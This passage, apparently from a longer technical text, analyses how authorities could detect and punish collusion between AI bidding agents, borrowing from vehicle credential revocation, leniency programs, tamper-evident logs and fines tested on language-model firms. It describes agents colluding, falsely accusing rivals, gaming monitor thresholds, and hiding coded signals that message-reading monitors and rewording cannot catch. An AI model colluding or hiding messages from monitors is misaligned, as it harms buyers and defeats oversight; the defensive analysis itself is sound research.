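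The laptop tender shows how this works. Suppose supplier A expects its next rigged contract to earn it $16,500 more than honest competition would. If nobody confesses, there is a 10% chance that the authority discovers the scheme and fines A $50,000, an expected cost of $5,000. Collusion is therefore worth $11,500 to A. Now suppose the authority offers immunity to the first supplier that confesses, and A believes that B will do so with probability r. Staying silent is then worth

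(1 − r) × $11,500 − r × $50,000

to A, compared with zero if A confesses. This is negative when r is above about 19%. A doesn't need to think that B will probably confess, because a modest doubt is enough to make confession the better choice. B can reason in the same way, which gives both of them a reason to be first.

Agents could make such a program work better in one respect, because they can keep complete logs and hand them over at once. Idowu and colleagues propose giving immunity to the first agent that breaks with the collusion and submits its logs, and smaller benefits to agents that disclose later. However, the fine and the immunity would have to apply to the supplier, because penalizing an agent would not deter collusion if the supplier can easily delete it or replace it with a slightly altered copy.

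Confessions are also hard to verify. A human informer can supply emails and minutes, but an agent might offer only its own summary of events. It might also falsely accuse a competitor to get that competitor excluded. Suppose A's agent claims that "Shipping looks slow this month" is a code telling B to stand aside. The agent could have invented the code by searching old messages for a phrase that fit B's past bids. A better test would be whether it can read the next few messages from B's agent and predict B's bids before the platform opens them. Several correct predictions that an outsider couldn't have made would be strong evidence of a private channel, provided B's agent doesn't learn about the confession and change its behavior.

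The race to confess also depends on each side doubting that the other will stay silent. If A's and B's agents run on the same model and have similar instructions, each may expect the other to reach the same decision. An agent that decides to stay silent could then be fairly confident that its partner will too, which would keep r low and the collusion stable. This is a conjecture, but it is another reason for a platform to want bidders on different models.

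Leniency could still work on agents that don't know they are colluding if it rewards a change in behavior instead of a confession. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee for markets in which algorithms keep prices high. The proposal guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays out only if the other sellers retaliate by cutting theirs. Retaliation then no longer hurts the first seller, so each seller has an incentive to cut first. In theory, prices fall to the competitive level at once and the guarantee never pays out.

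Agents might also learn to exploit leniency by colluding repeatedly and taking turns to confess. If A and B rig a tender, A confesses and keeps its profit, and B confesses next time, they can make money from the program. The authority can limit this by making confessors repay their gains and by granting each supplier immunity only once. To apply the second rule, the authority again needs to know whether a confessing agent acts for the same supplier as an earlier one.

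## Revocation and lesser sanctions

A misbehavior authority that believes the reports about a car must decide how to respond. The best-known sanction is *revocation*, the withdrawal of trust from a credential before it expires. People use the word for three different acts, and a system can perform one without the others.

| Act | How it works for a car | What a tampered unit can still do |
|---|---|---|
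| Refusing new credentials | The registration authority puts the device on an internal blacklist | Sign messages with the certificates it already holds |
| Telling others to reject existing credentials | The misbehavior authority puts the device on a public list | Broadcast signed messages, which receivers with the list ignore |
| Stopping the actor | Someone disables the unit or its keys | Nothing, unless the driver gets another unit |

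The American design uses both the blacklist and the public list. The blacklist alone would take effect slowly, because a car may already hold certificates for the next three years.

### How a revocation list works

A *certificate revocation list* (CRL) is a signed list of credentials that receivers should reject. An ordinary CRL has an entry for every revoked certificate, which would be impractical for cars. A car with 20 certificates a week has 20 × 52 × 3 = 3,120 in a three-year supply. Brecht and colleagues suggest identifiers of about 8 bytes for types of certificate that the authority has to list one by one. At that size, listing all of one car's certificates would take about 25 kilobytes, and listing those of 10,000 cars about 250 megabytes.

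The linkage values in pseudonym certificates allow a much shorter list. The authority publishes the car's two current seeds, one from each linkage authority, and the week they belong to. A receiver uses these to compute the linkage values of the car's 20 certificates for that week and rejects any message whose certificate contains one of them. For each later week, it hashes the seeds forward and does the same, so one entry covers all of the car's future certificates.

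The car's earlier journeys stay private, but anyone with the revocation list could track its later ones for as long as the unit kept transmitting, even if the only fault was a broken sensor.

Each entry in the revocation list takes about 40 bytes, 32 of them for the two seeds, so 10,000 entries fit in about 400 kilobytes. Brecht and colleagues assume that every manufacturer will provide at least that much storage. But the system should eventually serve 300 million cars, and 10,000 is only one in 30,000 of those. If one car in a thousand needed revoking, the list would grow to 12 megabytes. Cars with little storage would have to keep the entries that matter most to them, such as those for nearby or especially dangerous devices. The 2018 design had no clear way of marking such entries.

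Keeping the list short also gives the receiver more work, because it must expand 10,000 entries into 200,000 linkage values every week. The list must also reach the cars. Brecht and colleagues envisage sending it through roadside units, satellite radio, and cars that pass it on to other cars they meet. They cite a simulation in which one roadside unit supplied the whole Zurich area within a few hours. A car parked in an underground garage during those hours will still accept messages from a revoked device after it leaves, until it receives the list.

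An attacker who takes over the issuer of a revocation list could also revoke honest drivers' certificates. To limit the damage, each certificate specifies which series of lists can revoke it, so a compromised issuer can revoke only the devices under its own jurisdiction.

### Short-lived certificates and a faster method

Revocation lists would be unnecessary if certificates expired soon after issue, because the authority could refuse to renew them. Europe's standards rely on this approach. Brecht and colleagues rejected it for the United States because cars might not connect to the system often enough. Frequent renewal also creates a lot of traffic. If 300 million vehicles each fetched certificates once a day, the authorities would handle about 3,500 requests per second, and hourly renewal would raise that to about 83,000. With longer lifetimes, a car that the authority knows is sending false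 messages can keep sending them until its last certificate expires, which may take weeks.

*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, a 2024 conference paper by Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, proposes making the misbehaving car's own hardware stop signing. Each car has a protected chip that holds its keys and signs its messages. The authority regularly broadcasts a signed *heartbeat*, which contains the time and a list of recently revoked pseudonyms. If one of a chip's own pseudonyms is on the list, the chip stops signing altogether.

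A driver who has tampered with the car's software could block the heartbeats from reaching the chip. But the chip gets the time only from heartbeats, so its clock would stop and its messages would carry an old timestamp. Other cars reject messages whose timestamps are older than a fixed limit T.

This puts an upper limit on how long a revoked car can go on deceiving others. If the authority revokes it at time t₀, and it blocks every later heartbeat, its messages can't carry a timestamp later than t₀. A receiver accepts them until its own clock passes t₀ + T. That clock may itself be up to T behind the true time, so the last acceptance comes no later than

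t₀ + 2T.

If T is 30 seconds, the limit is one minute. The pseudonym has to stay on the list for only 30 seconds, because a chip locks itself if it later receives a message timestamped more than T ahead of its own clock. This keeps the list short. In a model with 800 pseudonyms, the list almost never reached 17 entries, even when a fifth of the participants were attackers.

Scopelliti and colleagues tested the method on 400 simulated cars, 10% of them malicious. The network lost 40% of the heartbeats and delayed another 40%. When a car's software passed on every heartbeat it received, revocation took a median of 17 seconds. When the software withheld any heartbeat that named its own car, the median rose to 32 seconds, and 99% of revocations took effect within 40 seconds. When receivers also used the list to reject messages, the median against the same attackers fell to 20 seconds.

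A short window speeds up revocation but may lock out honest cars that lose reception. A car parked for a long time also has to resynchronize before it can sign again. A 15-minute window makes such lockouts less likely but allows up to half an hour of false messages. The method also requires a protected chip in every car, and it fails if an attacker can break into the chip physically.

### Graded remedies and the way back

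Revocation is a heavy penalty for a fault in a satellite receiver. In the 2018 American design, the authority couldn't undo a revocation, so a revoked device had to repeat the whole enrollment process. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) sets out a range of milder remedies.

| Remedy | When it makes sense | How the device returns |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing but keep watching | The misbehavior is mild, brief, local or easy for receivers to filter out | It never left |
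| Update or repair | The cause is a broken part, a design error or a hijacked unit | It keeps working once fixed |
| Pause new certificates | The misbehavior will outlast the certificates that the device already holds | The authority resumes issuing |
| Revoke some certificates | The damage outweighs the cost of a longer list | The authority issues new certificates |
| Revoke all certificates | The damage outweighs that cost and a more expensive return | The authorities set up new linkage seeds |
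| Withhold activation codes | The damage outweighs the cost of sending codes to every car | The authority releases the code |

*Activation codes* are an alternative to revocation lists. A car stores its future certificates locked and needs a code to unlock those for each period. If the authority withholds a code from a misbehaving car, the car can't use that period's certificates, and receivers don't have to download and process a longer revocation list. However, all cars have to obtain codes regularly, even when the authority has suspended nobody.

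Pausing the issue of new certificates has no effect if a car already holds enough for three years and its fault will last only a month. 5GAA recommends suspension when the same device misbehaves repeatedly, endangers people, makes the system unusable or acts maliciously.

A suspended device might return automatically after a waiting period, or only after a remote check, a technician's inspection, or a hardware replacement followed by an inspection. All but the waiting period tie the device's return to evidence that the cause of the suspension is gone.

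5GAA complains that the V2X systems then being deployed had no rules for choosing among these remedies. Two cars with the same fault might therefore receive different treatment, which their owners would rightly consider unfair. As a starting point, 5GAA rates misbehavior by its impact, by how hard it is for a car to detect, and by how widespread and lasting it is. Each criterion has four levels, giving 64 combinations. The resulting ratings are debatable. For example, misbehavior that injures people and that no single car can detect rates only "medium" if it stays within a small area.

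On this scale, the rigged laptop tender would rate "low", because it causes no accident and affects one market. A procurement platform would need to measure impact in money and consider how a sanction affects the buyer. If the platform expelled suppliers A and B, the city would be left with C and D, which can't profitably bid much below $110,000. Expulsion might deter future bidders from colluding, but the city would pay more in the next tender than the $108,000 it paid the colluders. A fine that keeps A and B in the market, combined with closer supervision, could serve the city better.

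### When an agent is already at work

An agent may be halfway through a job when it is revoked. Agents often reach their tools through *gateways*, programs that check whether each request is authorized before passing it on. Gateways may keep their own copies of an agent's permissions, so a permission withdrawn at the source still works at any gateway whose copy has not been updated.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when some gateways don't learn of a revocation. A login server sent notice of a revocation to two receiving programs, each of which had to inform four gateways. The researchers then replayed 225 requests to create files or database records. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225. The researchers also ran a test in which they blocked the connection between one receiving program and its gateways. That program still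 acknowledged and stored the notice, so the login server recorded a successful delivery. The four gateways that had been cut off accepted all 112 requests assigned to them, and every one took effect.

The result was identical in 30 repetitions and in 30 more on a second set of machines. The 49.78% share reflects how many requests the researchers had assigned to the blocked gateways, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. But the experiment does show that an authority can have a valid receipt for a revocation while the agent continues to work.

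They also tried a live agent, built on gpt-4.1-mini, on ten tasks. They withdrew its authority just after its first request finished, before it saw the result. When all gateways got the notice, the agent made 31 further requests in 20 runs, and the gateways refused every one. When one path was blocked, it made 344 further requests, all successful, which produced 145 changes to files and databases. The agent completed few of its tasks correctly, so a more capable one might behave differently. The totals aren't directly comparable, because an agent that meets a refusal may give up.

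Liu and colleagues argue that a revocation is complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and independent records show that no forbidden change occurred during a stated period. In eight test cases for their monitoring software, only one revocation was complete. All eight would have counted as complete under a rule that relied on stored notices, and six under a rule that relied on the gateways' confirmations. Confirmations were insufficient partly because some arrived only after a forbidden change.

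Revocation does not reverse what an agent has already done. If A's agent has already submitted its bid of $108,000, the bid carries a valid signature made while the agent was authorized. The platform's rules would have to state whether such a bid stands. An important buyer might also want the platform to hold an agent's new requests until all gateways have confirmed the revocation.

### Authority passed on to other agents

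Agents can authorize other agents, so an authority that withdraws one permission must work out which other agents should lose theirs. Suppose the sales manager and the repairs manager at supplier A both authorize the same agent to look up stock, and that agent authorizes another at an outside warehouse. If the sales manager withdraws her permission, the stock agent still has the repairs manager's, and both agents should keep working.

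Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this reasoning into a rule. They treat agents as points in a network and each authorization as an arrow. An agent is authorized if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. If G is the network, e the withdrawn authorization, and reach(G) the set of agents with such a path, then the agents that should lose authority are

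reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

meaning those that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. Two searches through the network are enough to find them.

Simpler rules can revoke too much or too little. A rule that revokes everyone downstream of the withdrawn permission would stop both the stock agent and the warehouse's agent, disrupting the repairs department for no reason. If the sales manager alone had authorized the stock agent, a rule that covers only supplier A's own systems would stop that agent but leave the warehouse's agent with an authority that no longer had any basis.

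Withdrawals that arrive together can cause a subtler error. Suppose both managers withdraw their permission at once and the software evaluates each request separately. When it checks the sales manager's request, it finds that the repairs manager's permission remains, and vice versa. It therefore revokes nobody, although both permissions have been withdrawn. The software has to remove both arrows before it looks for paths.

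Agents with several sources of authority are common enough for the choice of revocation rule to matter. Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents, and repeated each 20 times. At least one agent was shared in this way in 13 of the 25 combinations, and in eight it was shared across organizations. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another valid source of authority after one was withdrawn. VERA preserved the agent in all 320, while revoking every downstream agent would have stopped it each time.

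The rule assumes that one valid permission is enough, so it would need changing for a company that requires two managers to approve. It also doesn't account for misbehavior by the agent itself. If the stock agent had carried messages between colluding bidders, the platform would have to revoke it even if a second manager's permission were still valid. VERA also determines only who should lose authority and doesn't deliver that result, so a correct result could still fail to reach a gateway.

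### The same model under a new key

Revoking an agent's key does not stop its operator from bringing the agent back. Suppose the platform proves that A's agent rigged the tender and revokes its key at every gateway. A can still start a copy with the same model, instructions and stored memory, and register it under a new key.

In vehicle networks, the registration authority blocks a revoked car's enrollment certificate so that the car can't simply request new pseudonyms. Scopelliti and colleagues require that revoked vehicles can't rejoin, but acknowledge that this is hard to combine with strong privacy. If nobody can trace a pseudonym back to its vehicle, a revoked car might enroll again unnoticed. Keeping revoked cars out without tracing every vehicle remains an open problem.

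The problem is worse for agents because there is no physical unit to block. The platform could ban something other than the key, but each alternative has a drawback.

| What the platform bans | How the agent could return | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|
| The key | Under a new key | Nobody |
| The model | On another model, with the old instructions and memory | Every honest bidder that uses the model |
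| The exact combination of model and tools | After a change to one tool | Honest bidders with the same setup |
| The supplier | Through a subsidiary or a front company | The supplier's honest agents and its customers |

Banning the supplier is the most promising sanction because the company profits from the collusion and is harder to replace than a key. A ban depends on knowing who owns each bidder.

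Whether a fresh start should count as a remedy depends on why the agent colluded. Resetting a car's unit can remove malicious software, and replacing a sensor can cure a fault. If the agreement between A and B existed only in their agents' memories, erasing those memories might end it. But if the agents kept prices high because they were told to maximize profit and learned that undercutting was unprofitable, new copies could learn the same thing in a few tenders. An equivalent of the technician's inspection would have to examine how the agent bids, since a new key and an empty memory are little evidence of how it will behave.

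A fine on the supplier avoids the problem of the new key, because the debt remains when the agent disappears.

### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether fines would stop language models from colluding. They start from a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p the probability that the authority detects and punishes it, and S the loss if it does. In the laptop tender, A gains $16,500 from each rigged contract. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be at least $165,000 to deter A. Neither a $50,000 fine nor the loss of a key that costs less than a dollar to replace would be enough.

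The experiment used a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their combined output rises. Two firms could each make two products, up to 100 units in total per round. One firm made product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. In the earlier study on which the experiment was modeled, the price of each product was $100 minus half the total number of units produced.

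With those figures, if the firms compete as usual, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to $70, and each firm's profit rises to $1,800. They don't need to communicate to do this, because each can see from the published quantities whether the other is staying out of its market.

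Each firm was a language model with instructions to maximize long-run profit. It saw up to 30 rounds of market history and could keep notes for itself. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. They compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- *No governance*: the firms received only their business instructions.
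- *Written rules*: the instructions also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring.
- *Monitored sanctions*: a program checked the published quantities for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and punished firms according to a public schedule.

The sanctions rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally to suspension for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a firm could earn relief from fines with two rounds of good conduct. Before every round, each firm read a notice giving its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

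The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The grade depended on how much more the firms specialized, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under ordinary competition. A complete division of the market earns a 4.

| | No governance | Written rules | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
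| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Written rules alone made almost no difference on average. They reduced collusion by Grok-4 Fast, whose average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the rules (3.60) than without them (2.93). Sanctions lowered the average grade in all six pairings. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, which suggests that a platform could not break up collusion just by requiring bidders to use different models.

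The program imposed sanctions in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also turned down 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behavior hadn't lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits for good conduct. The threat of punishment alone was therefore not enough for most pairs, and they changed course after being punished.

This is good evidence that penalties can change what such agents do when a written prohibition doesn't, but weaker evidence that the agents stopped colluding. The program punished specialization and dominance, and the grades measured the same two things, so a pair of firms could have improved its grade by making a little of both products while keeping total output low. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16%, but the researchers attribute this partly to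 the fines, so the figure doesn't show how much customers gained. The notices also repeatedly advised firms to diversify, so it is hard to separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

The monitor had advantages that a procurement platform would lack. It had data on every quantity, and its designers knew each firm's costs and could calculate what competition should look like. The city doesn't know that A could fill the order for $90,000. The experiment also didn't include firms known to be competing honestly, so it doesn't show how often the program would fine innocent firms. That error rate matters when the evidence is a market pattern and no message proves an agreement.

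With only two firms in the market, suspending one had the perverse effect of giving the other a temporary monopoly. Firms also could not enter or leave the market, so a firm fined 100% of its profits had to stay and pay, but a real supplier could close its account and return under another name.

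## Audit records and what reading them can miss

The program that fined firms in the simulated market had an accurate figure for everything they produced. A real authority has to collect its records, and in the American vehicle system they come almost entirely from reports, because no central archive holds the messages that cars broadcast. If nobody reports a false message, the misbehavior authority never learns of it.

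Storing every message that cars send would be difficult, partly because there would be so many. A car that sends ten messages a second for two hours a day sends 72,000 messages, so 300 million cars would send about 22 trillion a day. Storing them would also raise privacy problems. In its fact sheet *Connected Vehicles and Your Privacy*, the US Department of Transportation promised that the system would not collect or store personally identifiable information about people or vehicles. A database of where every car had been would make that promise hard to keep, even if it listed the cars under pseudonyms.

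A procurement platform could easily keep every message, because a tender might involve a few hundred short ones, all passing through the platform's own servers. The law is also starting to require logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). The requirement starts in December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute.

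### What a useful record needs

Zhao argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. For example, "Our bidding agent is honest" is too vague to check, but "A manager approved the exact price of every bid that A's agent submitted in March" can be checked if the records exist. One unapproved bid would contradict this claim, while supporting it takes evidence about every bid. If a necessary record is missing, the verdict should be "undecidable". The city cares most about whether the bidders chose their prices independently, but that claim is hard to put in this form because no record would settle it.

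A record that can support such checks needs five properties:

- *integrity*: nobody has changed or removed an entry after writing it
- *completeness*: every relevant event has an entry
- *attribution*: each entry shows which agent acted, and for whom
- *readability*: an auditor can tell from the entry what happened
- *lawful access*: the auditor has a right to see the entry, and people without that right can't

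Audit records can easily fail to establish who sent a message. Zhao constructed a teaching example in which a company's mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account, and the records can't show which happened. Similarly, an agent's note in its own log that a manager approved a bid is weaker evidence than a separate server's record of the manager approving that price.

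An audit log may omit details needed to detect collusion. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to name the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. A log of the laptop tender with only the required details might show that A's agent sent a message without showing that it went to B.

Lawful access is a reason to record less, since a log with every recipient and every word also contains the suppliers' trade secrets. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting access and storage time. This works for checking approvals but less well for detecting collusion, because an auditor can't know in advance which remark will matter.

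### A tamper-evident log

Cryptography deals best with integrity. Suppose the platform's log of the laptop tender has eight entries, d₀ to d₇, and d₅ is B's bid of $112,000. The platform condenses them into one short value with a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree:

1. It computes a hash of each entry, giving h₀ to h₇.
2. It joins neighboring hashes and hashes each pair, so that h₄₅ = H(h₄ ‖ h₅). This gives h₀₁, h₂₃, h₄₅ and h₆₇.
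3. It does the same again, giving h₀₁₂₃ and h₄₅₆₇.
4. It hashes those two together to get the *root*.

The platform signs the root and sends it to the city, the bidders and an auditor. If anyone later changes B's bid in the log, h₅ changes, and so do h₄₅, h₄₅₆₇ and the root.

To prove that B's bid is in the log, the platform supplies the bid and three hashes: h₄, h₆₇ and h₀₁₂₃. The auditor hashes the bid to get h₅, then hashes h₄ and h₅ together to get h₄₅. Hashing that with h₆₇ gives h₄₅₆₇, and hashing h₀₁₂₃ with h₄₅₆₇ gives the root. If this root matches the signed one, the bid was in the log when the platform signed it. The auditor never sees the other seven entries. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing 20 hashes for about a million entries.

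*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012) gives the general rule for such proofs and describes a second kind, which shows that entries have only been added to a log. Suppose the auditor kept the root, h₀₁₂₃, from when the log had four entries, and the platform now supplies h₄₅₆₇. If hashing these two values together produces the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

All of this works only if someone outside the platform has kept a root. Otherwise the platform could rewrite the whole log, recompute every hash and sign the result. It could also give the city one root and the bidders another, so the recipients need to compare roots.

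### Events that never reached the log

A hash tree protects the entries it contains, but Zhao proves that it can't show that the log is complete. Suppose A's agent sends B two messages in a month and logs both. In a second version of that month, it also sends a third message, offering to rig the tender, and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, so no check on the log alone can tell which version happened.

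Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks. In all of them, the only writer of the record was the *harness*, the program that runs an agent, calls tools on the model's behalf and logs what happened. They then made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. They had also given the harness a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, but the chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

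Audit records can also have gaps when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, 19 records lacked calls that the model had made.

Careful reading did not reliably identify altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

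Checking against a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept their own log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model and of every process the harness started. Software then compared the two records, looking for events the harness had left out and entries with no matching event. With all rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. One blind spot was the result of a run's last tool call, which never goes back to the model, so the outside log had only a success-or-failure code to compare with it.

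In the laptop tender, the platform is the natural choice to keep a second record, because it can log every bid and message that passes through its servers. An auditor can then compare that record with the suppliers' own logs.

### Signed receipts

A receipt is a signed statement about one action. Its holder can check it later without trusting the agent's log. What it proves depends on who signs it and when.

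*CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, produces a receipt for a decision made before the agent acts. The receipt links the action, the policy in force, the decision and the time. The software must save the record before it releases the action, so a failure to write the record stops the agent instead of leaving a gap in the log. But the receipt covers the log only up to that decision and can't rule out other, undisclosed logs.

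*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a scheme in which the service that receives an agent's request, rather than the agent, signs a receipt. The service signs with its own key, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. An agent that an attacker has hijacked can't forge these receipts because it doesn't have the services' keys. The overhead is small, since creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond and produces less than half a kilobyte, but Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026, as services gain little from issuing receipts.

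If a planted instruction had led A's agent to bid too high, such a receipt would help supplier A find out. It would help the city less, because supplier A owns the agent and can read the receipts, but also profits from the rigged tender. And when A's agent sends a message directly to B's agent, B's agent should sign the receipt, but it is the accomplice. Figuera acknowledges that a colluding service can sign false receipts, and suggests comparing receipts from several services that took part in the same action, but a private offer from A to B involves no other service.

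A search of a public log of receipts can also return incomplete results. If the log's operator returns only ten of 20 matching receipts, each of the ten still passes every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, using several independent logs, or having the operator sign a statement that the results are complete.

### Who audits the authority

An authority that can expel bidders or revoke cars' certificates might abuse this power by punishing an honest participant or ignoring reports about a favored one. The vehicle system guards against this mainly by dividing the work among separate organizations that log one another's requests.

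The web uses a more public system, Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that secure websites in open logs built on hash trees. A log's operator gives each applicant a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time. If the certificate doesn't appear, the promise is evidence against the operator. In *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a newer draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the authority logs every certificate it issues, and other organizations add their signatures after checking the log. Each certificate includes proof that it is in the log, so the authority can't issue a valid one in secret.

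A procurement platform could borrow both ideas. A sanction would take effect only if it came with proof that it was in a public log. When supplier D reported A and B, it would get a signed promise from the platform to log the report. If the platform then left the report out of the log, D could use the promise to prove it.

*Blackchain* applied a similar idea to vehicles in 2017. Nearby cars would form clusters and agree on what had happened. Groups of roadside units would combine these conclusions and send them to several misbehavior authorities, such as those of different countries. The authorities would decide together whether to revoke a vehicle's credentials, and publish the decision and its evidence on a shared ledger. Anyone could then repeat the check on the signed messages, and no one would have to trust any single authority.

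*Blackchain* acknowledges that its design might not be feasible, partly because clusters of moving cars may not last long enough to reach agreement. It also assumes that an attacker can use at most two pseudonyms at a time, whereas an American car has 20. *Blockchain-based Trust Management in Security Credential Management System for Vehicular Network* (2025) has the narrower aim of using a blockchain to manage the authorities that run the credential system.

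Publishing the evidence would achieve less in a tender than in a vehicle network. If the platform published its case against A and B, outsiders could check whether it had applied its own rules consistently, but there would be no false position for them to verify.

### Reading a perfect record

Suppose the platform has solved all of these problems. Its log contains every message between the bidders, unaltered and correctly attributed, and an auditor may read all of it. If A's agent offered in plain words to leave the monitors to B, the auditor can find that offer in the log.

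Reading a log may not reveal that two agents, A and B, are colluding through a private channel. An auditor might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that they are colluding, then read "Shipping looks slow this month". If a colluding agent would send that remark in that situation exactly as often as an honest one, the remark isn't evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 10%. If the same is true of the whole sequence of messages, her estimate should still be 10% at the end of the log. A more intelligent reader would do no better, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases.

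Denamganaï states this as a limit on any monitor that reads only messages. Show the monitor two messages, one coded and one innocent, and ask which is which. Let ε be the *relative entropy* between the two kinds of message, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The monitor picks correctly with a probability of at most

½ + √(ε/2).

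With ε at zero, the monitor is guessing. The mathematics is sound, so the argument's force depends on whether real agents meet its conditions.

**How the agents came to share the convention.** The coded message is useful only if B's agent can interpret it and the auditor can't, so the two agents need a secret convention. Staff at A and B could write one into their agents' instructions. The message log wouldn't show it, but an investigator with the power to demand those instructions would find it. In Denamganaï's simulated market, where the pair received its convention this way, the partner's private notes mentioned it in all 40 of the turns sampled. A message-only monitor is limited partly because it doesn't see notes like these.

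The agents could instead agree on a convention between themselves. If they did so in plain words on the platform, the log would contain that conversation. If the convention emerged gradually over many tenders, the log would cover that period, when coded messages might have fitted their context less well. Two agents running on the same model might share a convention from training without discussing it, but a monitor running on that model might share it too, and then the convention would not be secret from the monitor.

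In theory, two agents that share a secret key can hide messages in text that is statistically identical to ordinary text. In practice, leading models can already follow a hidden convention that someone gives them, and Motwani and colleagues found in 2024 that models were getting better at concealing messages.

Small mismatches add up over a long record. If each message contributes the same relative entropy ε, a log of n messages contributes nε, and the limit for telling a whole coded log from an innocent one rises accordingly:

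| Messages in the log | Total relative entropy, with ε = 0.0002 per message | Highest possible share of correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | no limit below 100% |

These figures are upper limits, and a real monitor may fall well short of them. Approaching them would require a very precise description of how honest agents write, which changes whenever a supplier updates its model or instructions. Still, the table suggests that colluders who often deal with each other run a greater risk of detection than those who exchange one remark.

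The match also has to hold in context, because an auditor who can compare messages with stock records may notice a mismatch that isn't visible in the text alone.

**Whether rewording removes the signal.** The platform could have software rewrite each message before delivering it, keeping the meaning and changing the words. This destroys any signal in the choice of words, but a signal in the choice of what to say survives. Let Y be the hidden instruction, Z the original message, Π(Z) the reworded one, M its meaning and X the public context. Denamganaï shows that

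I(Y; Π(Z) | X) ≤ H(M | X).

The left side is the information about the instruction that remains after rewording, and the right side is the uncertainty about what the sender will say. If A's agent is equally likely to make any of eight remarks, up to three bits can survive, and telling B whether to compete or stand aside takes one bit.

In one experiment that Denamganaï cites, rewording messages cut the hidden content of the researchers' own encodings to about three bits per kilobyte of text. In another, one-bit signals that researchers had optimized against rewording still got through more than 90% of the time. Rewording is therefore useful against agents that need to pass long secret messages, such as the contents of a stolen file, but weak against bidders who only need to pass a yes or no.

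Rewording also has drawbacks for honest bidders. In Denamganaï's own experiments, an AI judge found that the software kept the meaning in 231 of 240 rewordings, and one of the other nine might have been a delivery promise. Changing even one word also invalidates the sender's signature. The platform could store the signed original and deliver the new version under its own signature, but the recipient would then have to trust the platform about what the sender wrote.

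To shrink the channel further, the platform would have to restrict what agents can say. It could replace free text with a form that has a single field for the delivery date, and round all bids to the nearest $1,000 so that the last digits can't carry a message. Each restriction leaves fewer choices in which to hide an instruction, but the platform can't remove every choice, because bidders have to be free to set their prices.

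### What no reader can find

Even a perfect log covers only the channels it monitors. The sales managers of A and B could rig the tender by phone, or their agents could exchange messages on another website. To prevent unlogged communication between agents in their experiments, Dai and colleagues confined them to a network whose only exit was the logging software, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. The platform can't do the same, because the bidding agents run on the suppliers' own computers. An auditor who finds no suspicious messages therefore can't tell whether A and B never conspired or did so elsewhere.

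Collusion through shared incentives can also escape an audit, because the agents never send a message arranging it. If the agents of A and B have each learned not to undercut the other, their remarks about shipping are only about shipping, and the auditor could read every message correctly without finding any sign of collusion. She might learn more from the agents' instructions if, for example, a supplier had tied its agent's reward to the two companies' combined profit. But if each supplier told its agent to maximize the supplier's own profit, the instructions would look the same as an honest bidder's.

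## Tests that examine what agents do

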